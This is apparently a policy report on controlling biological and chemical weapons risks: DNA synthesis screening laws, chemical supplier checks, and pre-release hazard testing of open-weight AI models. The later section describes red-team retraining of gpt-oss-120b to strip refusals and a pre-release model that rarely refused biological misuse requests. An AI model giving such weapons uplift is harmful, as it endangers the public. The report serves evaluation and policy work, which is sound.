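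However, large manufacturers may also benefit if compliance costs drive out smaller rivals. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent this kind of regulatory capture. Whether they do will depend on the price of verification. Small companies should be able to manage a uniform rule if they can buy screening from a verified outside firm, but may not if they have to build and certify their own systems.

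States could act before Congress does. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties, and New York legislators have also introduced a bill. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, credits California for acting but warns that separate state rules would be hard to administer and would leave gaps. The same objection applies to separate national rules and is the main argument for an international rule.

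### The law in Europe, New Zealand and China

The European Commission proposed the most complete law on 16 December 2025, as part of a biotechnology act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that it would require screening by all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The EU is expected to adopt the act in 2027, but its governments and parliament can still change it.

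Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It covers both sequence and customer checks and recommends closer scrutiny as the risk rises. Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening mandatory and leave the details to a regulator, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

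China has no binding national duty to screen, and Mehta and Hopkins call it the largest market without even national guidance. But some of its biggest suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen customers and orders. These suppliers have attested that they comply, so a Chinese law could start from procedures that leading Chinese companies already say they follow. Their attestations are weak evidence of how well they screen, and don't cover suppliers outside the consortium.

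American rules may spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because customers in the United States account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such rules could plausibly reduce risk in about half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell to Americans. The estimate fits a law like S. 3741 better than NSTM-6, which affects only purchases by recipients of federal funding. Even under a law, a foreign company could screen only its American orders unless the law required it to screen all of them.

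### How well the software detects hazards

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of hazardous proteins that screening software might miss. The variants were computer designs that looked likely to work, but the team did not show they would cause harm. The team also showed that developers could update the software to catch more of the variants. Other researchers then tested the design process in a laboratory with harmless proteins. Their results suggested that the tools they tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

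In a harder follow-up test, the Microsoft-led team examined whether the software could still recognise AI-designed variants from short pieces (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They divided 5,505 sequences, most of them variants from the earlier study that were likely to work, into about 700,000 pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides. To measure false alarms, they also prepared about 170,000 pieces from 1,036 harmless sequences. They ran both sets through software from four providers and counted a sequence as flagged if the software flagged at least one of its pieces.

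The team scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of both missed hazards and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of hazardous sequences the tool flagged, and TN is the number of harmless sequences it cleared. FP is the number of harmless sequences it wrongly flagged, and FN is the number of hazardous sequences it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. In a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences, a tool that classified 90% of each group correctly would score 0.8, and one that classified 75% of each correctly would score 0.5. The study used about five times as many hazardous sequences as harmless ones, so its scores do not convert into percentages this simply.

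Two of the four tools performed about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as they had on whole sequences. A third missed too many hazards, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four providers' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Separate work had already shown that all four tools could detect pieces that short, or shorter, from known natural hazards.

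These results support the 50-nucleotide threshold in NSTM-6, since some existing software can meet it even against AI-designed variants. They also show why NIST needs to test screeners, because two suppliers could both comply with a rule that only required "screening" and still differ widely in what they catch.

The study probably overstates how well the software would perform in use. The team mostly chose variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole sequences, so the results measure how much accuracy the tools lose on short pieces, not what share of all possible hazards they would detect. Several authors work for companies that sell DNA or develop screening software. The team has good reason to restrict access to its data, which could help an attacker, but the restriction makes the results harder to check. Independent tests by NIST would be more convincing.

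Screening software will also need replacing eventually. Wittmann and colleagues warn that sequence comparison will fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Current tools seem largely unable to do this. Researchers are developing software to predict what a sequence does, and systems to combine evidence from several orders with information about the customer, but neither is ready for everyday use. A legal duty should therefore require a level of performance and leave the method open, so that suppliers can adopt better software without a change in the law.

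Suppliers have performed much worse than the screening software. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes an exercise in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered hazardous genetic material from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The exercise tested the whole process from order to delivery, including the customer check, and better software alone would not have exposed the fictitious customer. The result is also a reason to doubt that consortium membership proves good screening, in China or anywhere else. Regular test orders like these are probably the best way for a regulator to find out whether suppliers do what they promise.

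### What an international clause would have to specify

A model clause, drawing on NSTM-6 and the proposals in Congress and the EU, might contain six duties:

1. Each party requires everyone on its territory who makes, resells or exports synthetic DNA or RNA to verify customers and screen orders before shipping. It places equivalent duties on makers of benchtop synthesizers. The customer's source of funding makes no difference.
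2. Suppliers use only screening systems that an independent body has tested against a common standard. A technical annex contains the standard, and the parties review it every two years.
3. Suppliers screen exports as carefully as domestic sales, and each party admits imports only from suppliers that meet the standard.
4. Each party accepts suppliers that another party has certified, but may suspend this acceptance if tests show that a supplier's screening does not work.
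5. The parties publish the standard but protect the detailed list of sequences of concern and the results that would reveal weaknesses.
6. Suppliers refuse orders that they cannot resolve, report them to their national authority and keep records for at least eight years.

The first duty would require the United States to change its law. NSTM-6 governs how grant recipients spend their money, so it could not satisfy a promise to cover every supplier. Congress would have to pass something like S. 3741. The clause would also have to specify whether it covers smaller cases, such as a university that makes DNA for its own departments. Exempting internal work would make the rule cheaper, but it would let large institutions skip checks that a small company must perform.

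A common standard should set at least the share of hazardous test sequences that a system must catch and the share of harmless ones that it may wrongly flag. If it set only the first, a supplier could pass by flagging nearly everything, and legitimate customers would wait weeks for their orders. The 50-nucleotide threshold belongs in the technical annex with these numbers, because the parties may want to change it sooner than they could amend a treaty.

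Deciding who writes the standard is more political. NIST has done much of the technical work, but China is unlikely to accept a standard that an American agency can rewrite alone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would be more neutral, and much of the industry already supports an ISO standard on making synthetic DNA and RNA. Governments could start from that standard and let NIST, a Chinese body and others test suppliers against the same requirements.

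A national screening law needs to cover exports explicitly. Otherwise, it could protect the country's own residents while letting companies sell unscreened DNA abroad. Existing export controls cover some biological materials, but Mehta and Hopkins note that these controls have historically relied on lists of products. An exporter might therefore need a licence to sell a listed item but have no duty to check who is buying anything else.

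Mutual recognition would save suppliers from needing a separate certification in every country. It requires some trust, and there is little between the United States and China. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust already discourages the two countries from sharing information about suspicious customers. Test orders could help, because a foreign authority could check a supplier's performance without seeing its software or customer files. The clause would have to permit such tests and set safe procedures for them, since an unannounced foreign test order for hazardous DNA would otherwise look like an illegal attempt to buy it.

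The list of sequences of concern is a harder problem because a detailed public list would show people which sequences are dangerous, but a government will hesitate to enforce a list it cannot inspect. The parties could let a few vetted experts from each country examine the list, or ask a neutral body to hold it and answer suppliers' queries without releasing the contents. Either way, suppliers would want assurance that screeners would not copy their customers' designs, which may be trade secrets.

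Some secrecy about suppliers may also be useful. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 that include screening by more than 80% of suppliers, and they want disclosure rules that do not help attackers identify the weakest companies. A public list of approved suppliers, such as the one NSTM-6 creates, fits poorly with such rules while approval is optional, because it shows by omission which suppliers lack approval. If the law required every supplier to have approval, the list would reveal much less.

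### Does screening fit the Biological Weapons Convention?

Supporters can present screening as a way for states to carry out the promises they made decades ago in the Biological Weapons Convention. Article III forbids parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone acquire them. Article IV requires them to prevent work on such weapons at home as well as prohibit it. A government that lets companies sell hazardous DNA to unidentified customers is arguably doing too little to prevent such work.

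Screening also suits the convention's general-purpose criterion, under which legality depends on purpose. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker may order the same gene, and no sequence check can tell them apart. The customer check and the human review therefore look for evidence of purpose. Banning a list of sequences would fit the treaty less well because it would stop legitimate research.

The Biological Weapons Convention gives governments a strong reason to adopt a screening duty, but it does not clearly require one. Article IV leaves each party to choose the necessary measures, and most parties have belonged to the treaty for decades without requiring companies to check DNA orders. Governments would still have to agree on what a screening duty should contain.

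A country whose scientists were repeatedly refused by foreign suppliers could argue that screening violated Article X. Under that article, parties have the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and they should avoid hampering one another's development. The argument would be strong if suppliers rejected customers because of their nationality, but much weaker if they applied the same published criteria to everyone and explained any refusals.

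### Cost and access for poorer countries

Screening could harm scientists in poorer countries even if the rules treated everyone alike. A supplier can quickly verify a famous university, but it may know nothing about a small laboratory with few publications and no biosafety office. That laboratory would face more questions and wait longer for its DNA. The supplier might even refuse a small order as not worth the trouble. These delays and refusals could slow work on local diseases and the response to outbreaks, which would undermine the security that screening is meant to provide.

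Suppliers in these countries would also have to pay for screening software, trained reviewers and certification, and they have fewer orders over which to spread the expense. Mehta and Hopkins report that nearly all the independent firms that sell screening services are American. They see this as an opportunity for the United States and recommend tax incentives and export finance to help the industry grow. Other governments could see the plan as making their laboratories pay American companies for permission to do biology. China could object on the same grounds, and it has the means to develop its own screening services.

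A clause that came with practical help could answer much of this objection. Richer parties could pay for free screening software and for a regional office that verified laboratories once, so that suppliers did not each have to repeat the work. The clause could also set a deadline for decisions on flagged orders and give customers a right to appeal. Small suppliers could have extra time to comply, although a long exemption would recreate the gap the clause was meant to close.

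Countries without DNA manufacturers could meet most of the duty by admitting DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers, which would screen orders before shipping. Their governments would need customs rules and a contact point for reports, but no testing laboratory. Their scientists would still face any delays and higher prices, so the right of appeal and the shared verification offices would matter most to these countries.

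## Is there a comparable chokepoint for chemical weapons?

Chemical supply has no single chokepoint comparable to DNA synthesis in biology. Thousands of companies sell chemicals, nearly all their customers are honest, and a seller can learn little about a buyer's plans from an order for a common solvent. The nearest equivalent is the firms that make molecules to order, because their customers have to specify the molecule. Governments can require other suppliers to check who their customers are, but those checks will probably stop fewer attackers than good DNA screening would.

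### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including agents that armies developed as weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (ingredients) that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses in bulk.

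Each year, governments must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) what their chemical plants have made. For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, they must also declare the activities they expect the following year, as described in the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals must generally be declared too. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. It also compares exporters' figures with importers' figures and helps governments explain the differences.

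This system can reveal a government or large company that is making something it should not, but it is too slow to stop an individual purchase. The UK government says it submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, within the deadline. A sale in January 2024 could therefore have taken 14 months to be reported to the OPCW, probably as part of a larger total. Inspectors visit plants and do not see a distributor's individual sales, so the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists* goes too far in crediting verification with ensuring that nobody diverts scheduled chemicals to illicit uses.

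Individual buyers are a matter for national law. Each party to the convention must criminalise the banned acts and ensure that people make, transfer and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. In March, the OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of the 193 parties had laws covering all the basic measures and 36 had laws covering some. The other 26 had no such law or had sent no information.

Some attackers may be able to use old stocks instead of buying anything. OPCW investigators have identified the Islamic State as the perpetrator of one chemical attack in Syria, where leftovers from the former government's weapons programme remain a concern. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and found them gone. Syrian officials later told the team that the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Duties on suppliers don't affect old stocks,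 which governments have to find and destroy. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for that work.

### Export controls and precursor laws

The Australia Group, founded in 1985, is an informal arrangement among more than 40 countries. They agree on common lists of chemical precursors, production equipment and biological materials, and each member requires its exporters to get a licence before selling a listed item abroad. Members can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for a weapon. The United States, Britain and France belong to the group, but China and Russia do not, although both have their own export controls. The group's rules are not legally binding and do not cover sales within a country.

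Precursor laws cover domestic sales, but most target drugs or explosives. Under Britain's Poisons Act, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons as well as certain explosives precursors, and sellers must report suspicious transactions.

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking is also a precedent for making chemical companies report their customers, though for a different crime. Its parties, which include all five permanent members of the Security Council, must monitor international trade in listed drug precursors, and manufacturers, traders and retailers must tell the authorities about suspicious orders.

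| Control | Where it could stop a non-state buyer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 limits | At the seller, since hardly anyone may lawfully supply these chemicals | Covers only listed chemicals |
| Declarations and inspections | At a declared plant, if someone notices missing stock | Works on annual figures |
| Export licences | Before the goods leave the country | Does not cover domestic sales |
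| Precursor laws | At the point of sale | Depends on national lists and alert sellers |
| Criminal law | Whenever the police learn of the plan | Someone has to tell them |

### Why a chemical order reveals less than a DNA order

A regulator would have to supervise far more chemical suppliers than DNA suppliers. One trade association represents more than 1,300 chemical distributors, according to the OPCW (2022), and that figure excludes many manufacturers, retailers and online sellers.

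The range of products is also enormous. The EU's main chemical safety law covers tens of thousands of substances (Weizman, 2026, *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*). Many of the substances that worry governments have ordinary uses. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* lists medicines, perfumes, batteries, fertilisers, plastics and dyes among the products that depend on drug precursors. Weapons precursors in Schedules 2 and 3 have a similar mix of customers.

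The biggest difference is that a single check reveals less about a chemical order than about a DNA order. A DNA order that matches a known hazard is a reason to look closely at the customer, whereas thousands of honest companies may buy the same chemical as someone planning an attack. The danger depends on the buyer's intent, which can't be determined from the name of the substance.

False alarms would therefore be a worse problem than they are for DNA. Suppose one in 10 million sales of a group of chemicals is for a weapon, and sellers report that sale along with one in every 10,000 honest ones. The authorities would receive about 1,000 mistaken reports for each correct one. These numbers are invented, but under any realistic numbers, an individual report would not be strong evidence of a chemical plot. Reports become more useful if the same office also handles explosives, drugs and poisons,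 because more of them will then help it detect a crime of some kind.

### Why lists cover new and common chemicals poorly

A control list works best for substances that are dangerous, already known and rarely needed. Some toxic chemicals are so common in industry that strict controls on every sale would be unworkable. A list also cannot include a new chemical before someone has thought of it.

Adding to the schedules takes time. After attackers used an unlisted nerve agent in Britain in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add new entries to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. This was the first expansion of the schedules since the convention came into force in 1997. Entries can, however, cover whole families of related molecules. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments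 had declared by the end of 2023. But the OPCW's advisers estimate that thousands of possible relatives of known agents fall outside the current controls and might be similarly lethal.

Drug law has had the same problem for years. The European Commission says criminal networks increasingly use "designer precursors", substances with no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. In December 2025 it proposed a single regulation to replace two existing ones and allow faster controls. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the new rules would apply only after a delay of at least two years.

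The convention's general-purpose criterion closes this gap in law, but it helps a sales clerk much less because the clerk cannot see the buyer's purpose. A useful supplier duty would need a list for routine checks and a separate rule for suspicious orders, whether or not the chemical is listed.

### What the OPCW and its advisers have said about AI

The OPCW's director-general told the 2025 session of its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, that AI was a priority, but urged members to keep other technologies in view (OPCW 2025). A temporary working group of the board, with 15 members from 14 countries, studied AI throughout that year. China hosted one of the group's meetings, and the United States and the EU helped fund its work, so rival governments can evidently cooperate on this subject at the level of expert advice.

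*Artificial Intelligence*, the group's March 2026 report, explains that illicitly making highly toxic chemicals used to require precursors, special equipment, willing suppliers and practical skill built up over years. AI tools can now help with the planning, which lowers one of these barriers and saves time. The group relied mainly on published reviews and expert briefings, so its findings are more reliable on the direction of change than on the size of the change.

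In the best-known study in this field, Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a commercial drug-discovery model could propose tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Nobody made the molecules, and the predictions could be wrong. Even a correct design can't harm anyone until someone obtains the materials and succeeds in making the molecule. The study showed that design was becoming easier, which strengthens the case for controls on these later, physical steps.

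Automation could weaken some of those controls. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers submit over the internet. The working group warns that customers who combine such services with AI planning tools may be able to have complex molecules made without buying chemicals or equipment themselves. Monitoring purchases would then miss some of this activity. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but commercial versions are spreading.

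The group also wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs of AI misuse. Two of the four signs it suggests are unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning platforms and the use of anonymous connections for sensitive requests. Only a company that can see what its users are doing could detect these, so neither would work for an open-weight model run at home. The other two are acquiring or making suspicious chemicals and rapidly producing new precursors. Suppliers and laboratories could notice these whatever model the customer had used.

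None of the group's 16 recommendations would create a legal duty for suppliers or AI developers. They mostly concern monitoring, training and the OPCW's own use of AI, including a search for gaps in the schedules. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern AI misuse. Governments could still impose duties on chemical companies, because the convention already obliges governments to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for lawful purposes.

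### Customer checks and suspicious-transaction reports

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are, and the OPCW is adapting this practice for chemical sales. OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes draft guidelines to help manufacturers and distributors confirm that a buyer is legitimate. Experts wrote a first draft in Sri Lanka in 2024 and agreed on a fuller version in Kenya in February 2025. Governments then nominated reviewers, as set out in OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Review of the Indicative Guidelines* (2025), and a wider group reviewed the text that December. The guidelines are voluntary and aimed at small companies and countries with limited resources.

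A binding version could require sellers of listed chemicals to record the buyer's identity, business and intended use. For unlisted chemicals, sellers would only have to report orders that made no sense for the customer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) is already much like this for explosives precursors. It has sections on licences, passing information along the supply chain, verification upon sale, staff training, and reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. Companies must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, and online marketplaces have to report them too.

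Evidence that such laws prevent attacks is thin. The EU's first regulation on explosives precursors dates from 2013. When the European Commission reviewed it, most member states had run campaigns to inform businesses, but the Commission thought it was too early to draw conclusions from the data on licences, reports and enforcement. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission wanted better reporting, more information for companies further down the supply chain, and rules that covered professional users as well as the general public. The EU adopted a new regulation in 2019 because the threat from homemade explosives remained high. The EU's experience shows that governments can run a reporting system across a large market, but not how many attackers the system stopped.

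Reports from suppliers can work. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas, and a jury later convicted the student of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. The case involved explosives, but the supplier noticed that the order did not fit the customer, and other suppliers would learn to do the same under a duty to report. We can infer little from one success about how often sellers miss such orders.

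### Firms that make molecules to order

Custom synthesis firms make small amounts of unusual chemicals for drug companies and researchers. Contract laboratories, including cloud laboratories, carry out experiments for customers. Like DNA suppliers, these businesses can learn from an order what the customer wants made. A firm has to know which molecule it is making, so it can compare the structure with the schedules, estimate the molecule's toxicity and ask why the customer wants it. A customer who used AI to design a new molecule would still have to submit the design.

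The number of firms may also be manageable, at least for cloud laboratories. A RAND study cited by the working group identified 15 organisations that run them, although public information is limited. The custom synthesis industry is larger and more scattered.

A duty on these firms could follow the DNA model, with a chemist reviewing doubtful orders. The working group lists similar possible measures for companies that sell synthesis-planning software, including identity checks and filters for prohibited or especially hazardous designs. These measures make more sense for laboratories, which can always decline to do the work. Software that people can download and run privately has the same weakness as an open-weight model.

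Checking molecules would be less reliable than checking DNA. Many useful medicines and pesticides are toxic, so toxicity warnings would often be false alarms. Toxicity predictions for new molecules are also uncertain. These firms don't seem to have faced a public test like the one that nearly all the DNA suppliers failed. Regulators should run one, with harmless stand-ins, before they rely on the firms' assurances.

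### The burden on trade

The chemical industry's main objection is cost. Distributors handle large volumes and have many repeat customers, and a check that takes an hour could cost more than the profit on a small sale. The political climate in Europe favours this argument. Weizman describes how the Commission's priorities have shifted from the environment to industrial competitiveness, and the Commission says its drug-precursor proposal will simplify legitimate trade as well as tighten controls.

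Some developing countries have long argued that the Australia Group's export controls violate Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. They would probably say the same of supplier checks that rejected customers because of where they lived.

The EU's explosives law offers a partial answer. A seller who has verified a business customer within the past year need not do so again if the new purchase resembles earlier ones. A chemical weapons duty could use the same exemption and keep full checks for new customers, unusual orders and custom-made molecules. Most trade would continue as before. The cost would fall mainly on custom synthesis firms and contract laboratories, which already discuss each job with the customer and so can add a few questions more cheaply than a warehouse can.

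## What would a duty to test models before release require, and can it work for open weights?

Before publishing a model's weights, developers under a testing duty would have to measure how much the model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. They would also need to test retrained versions, because other people can retrain the model once its weights are public. OpenAI tested a deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, so the method is practical for at least a large company. A duty only to test and report leaves open-weight models legal, but it can't stop a developer from publishing a model that testing has shown to be dangerous.

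### The steps of an evaluation

A pre-release hazard evaluation that suits open-weight models has seven steps:

1. The developer defines the threat: who the attacker is, what they want to do and what help they would have without the model.
2. It tests the model's knowledge and its practical help. Written questions measure the first, and tasks such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure measure the second.
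3. It runs a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it retrains its own model toward harmful use to learn what others could do after release.
4. It compares the results with those of models that anyone can already download.
5. Outside experts check the method and run some tests themselves.
6. The developer decides what to do, using a threshold it wrote down beforehand.
7. It publishes a summary without the hazardous questions, answers or training material.

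Whether a model fails a test can depend on how the test defines the danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon defined the threat for a study of attack planning. For biology and chemistry, the imagined attacker had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. The attack had to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Some participants planned with a search engine and others with a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions for all four types of weapon in the study, but it improved the plans enough to count as material uplift only for radiological weapons. A rule triggered by expert-quality instructions would therefore have applied to the model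 for all four types, while a rule triggered by material uplift would have applied only for radiological weapons.

Zhang wants developers to specify six things about the attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is little help to an amateur with a month might be a lot of help to a funded group with a year. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A pass means only that the testers found no danger from the types of attacker and methods they tested.

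### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, after delaying it in July for more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment, which assumed a technically skilled attacker with specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build an equally good one from scratch. That budget is large compared with the cost of the original training, which took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour.

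OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. It also trained the model further on biology and web research. OpenAI kept the resulting weights private and described the training only in outline, because a worst-case test produces a more dangerous model than the one under review. A law requiring such tests would also have to require developers to secure or destroy the models the tests produce.

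| What the test measured | Expert benchmark | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The release version scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it beat the expert benchmark, so a regulator who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

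On these four tests, the retrained model was one point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and worse on the other three. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below that level too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, for example with better software around the model or more training on the material OpenAI had filtered out. The published tests are also weak evidence about chemical weapons, which OpenAI's category includes, because they concern biology.

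Three outside reviewers examined the method: the AI evaluation group METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For instance, it added training data on fixing laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

METR (2025) conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was wise. METR's main remaining concern was the thresholds, which OpenAI said it had registered internally in advance but did not share or explain. The outside reviewers improved the tests, but without the thresholds they could not check OpenAI's decision. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for deciding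 without external oversight.

### How governments and researchers tested open models in 2026

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, dates from the days between the model's launch and the planned publication of its weights. This is a useful precedent because evaluators can test a model during that interval, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. But the assessment focused on cyberattacks, and evaluators cannot retrain a model through an online service, so the developer would have to give them the weights for that.

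CAISI also assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI tested the safeguards only against cleverly worded prompts, not against users who run the model themselves.

Outside researchers have looked more directly at practical help with biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, on three tasks that require both biology and programming. Every model beat the median human expert on every task, and the two open models rarely refused. The models were weakest where they had to find a new solution instead of applying a published one. The tasks cover only a few steps of laboratory work, and each had only 9 to 13 human participants. Even so, the results suggest that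 open models have improved since gpt-oss, which fell short of experts on most of OpenAI's tests a year earlier.

Government testing has sometimes been fast but of little use to the public. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

An outside review can be quick. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its external filters turned off, rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused them all. Such a late fix would achieve little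 for an open-weight model. SecureBio also tested an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, which is the kind of access reviewers of an open model would need most.

### How each release can justify the next

OpenAI's second argument for publishing gpt-oss-120b was that withholding it would have done little to protect anyone, because even after retraining it was only slightly more capable in biology than open models already available. This reasoning is sensible for a single release.

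OpenAI retrained its own model for harmful uses but did not do the same to its rivals' models, so the comparison probably overstated how much harmful capability gpt-oss-120b added.

The problem is that the baseline changes as other developers release models. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. When Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2 partway through, OpenAI added both to the comparison. Their performance confirmed that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open models could do. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba then released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that tests carefully can therefore find its release easier to justify because others released models without testing them carefully.

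Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than *d* points above the best model already public. If the best public model scores *c* today, then after *n* releases the best could score as much as

*c* + *nd*

If *d* is 3 points, ten releases could each pass the test and together raise the maximum by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

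A law could fix the problem by freezing the baseline. It could compare each model with what a person could do on a set date, or with no AI at all, and cap the total increase. California's SB 53 has a version of this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same one. But once one country's developers had passed the cap, a frozen baseline would stop everyone else from publishing models that added nothing to the danger.

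### What the law already requires

Several governments require some testing or disclosure, but their laws vary considerably in strength. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

| Law | Main duty | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce serious risks | Partial exemption, which ends when a model poses "systemic risk" |
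| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No general exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Duties depend on the developer's size |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Duties depend on the developer's size |
| China's 2023 rules | Assess and file certain public AI services before launch | Cover services to the public in mainland China |

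The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. Developers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

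Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice from July 2025. Signatories must always consider the risk of chemical and biological weapons, must usually involve outside evaluators, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Mistral signed while Meta refused. The Act also lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, this power would matter little unless the Commission used it before publication.

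American state laws mainly require disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier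 developers. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore the framework it publishes.

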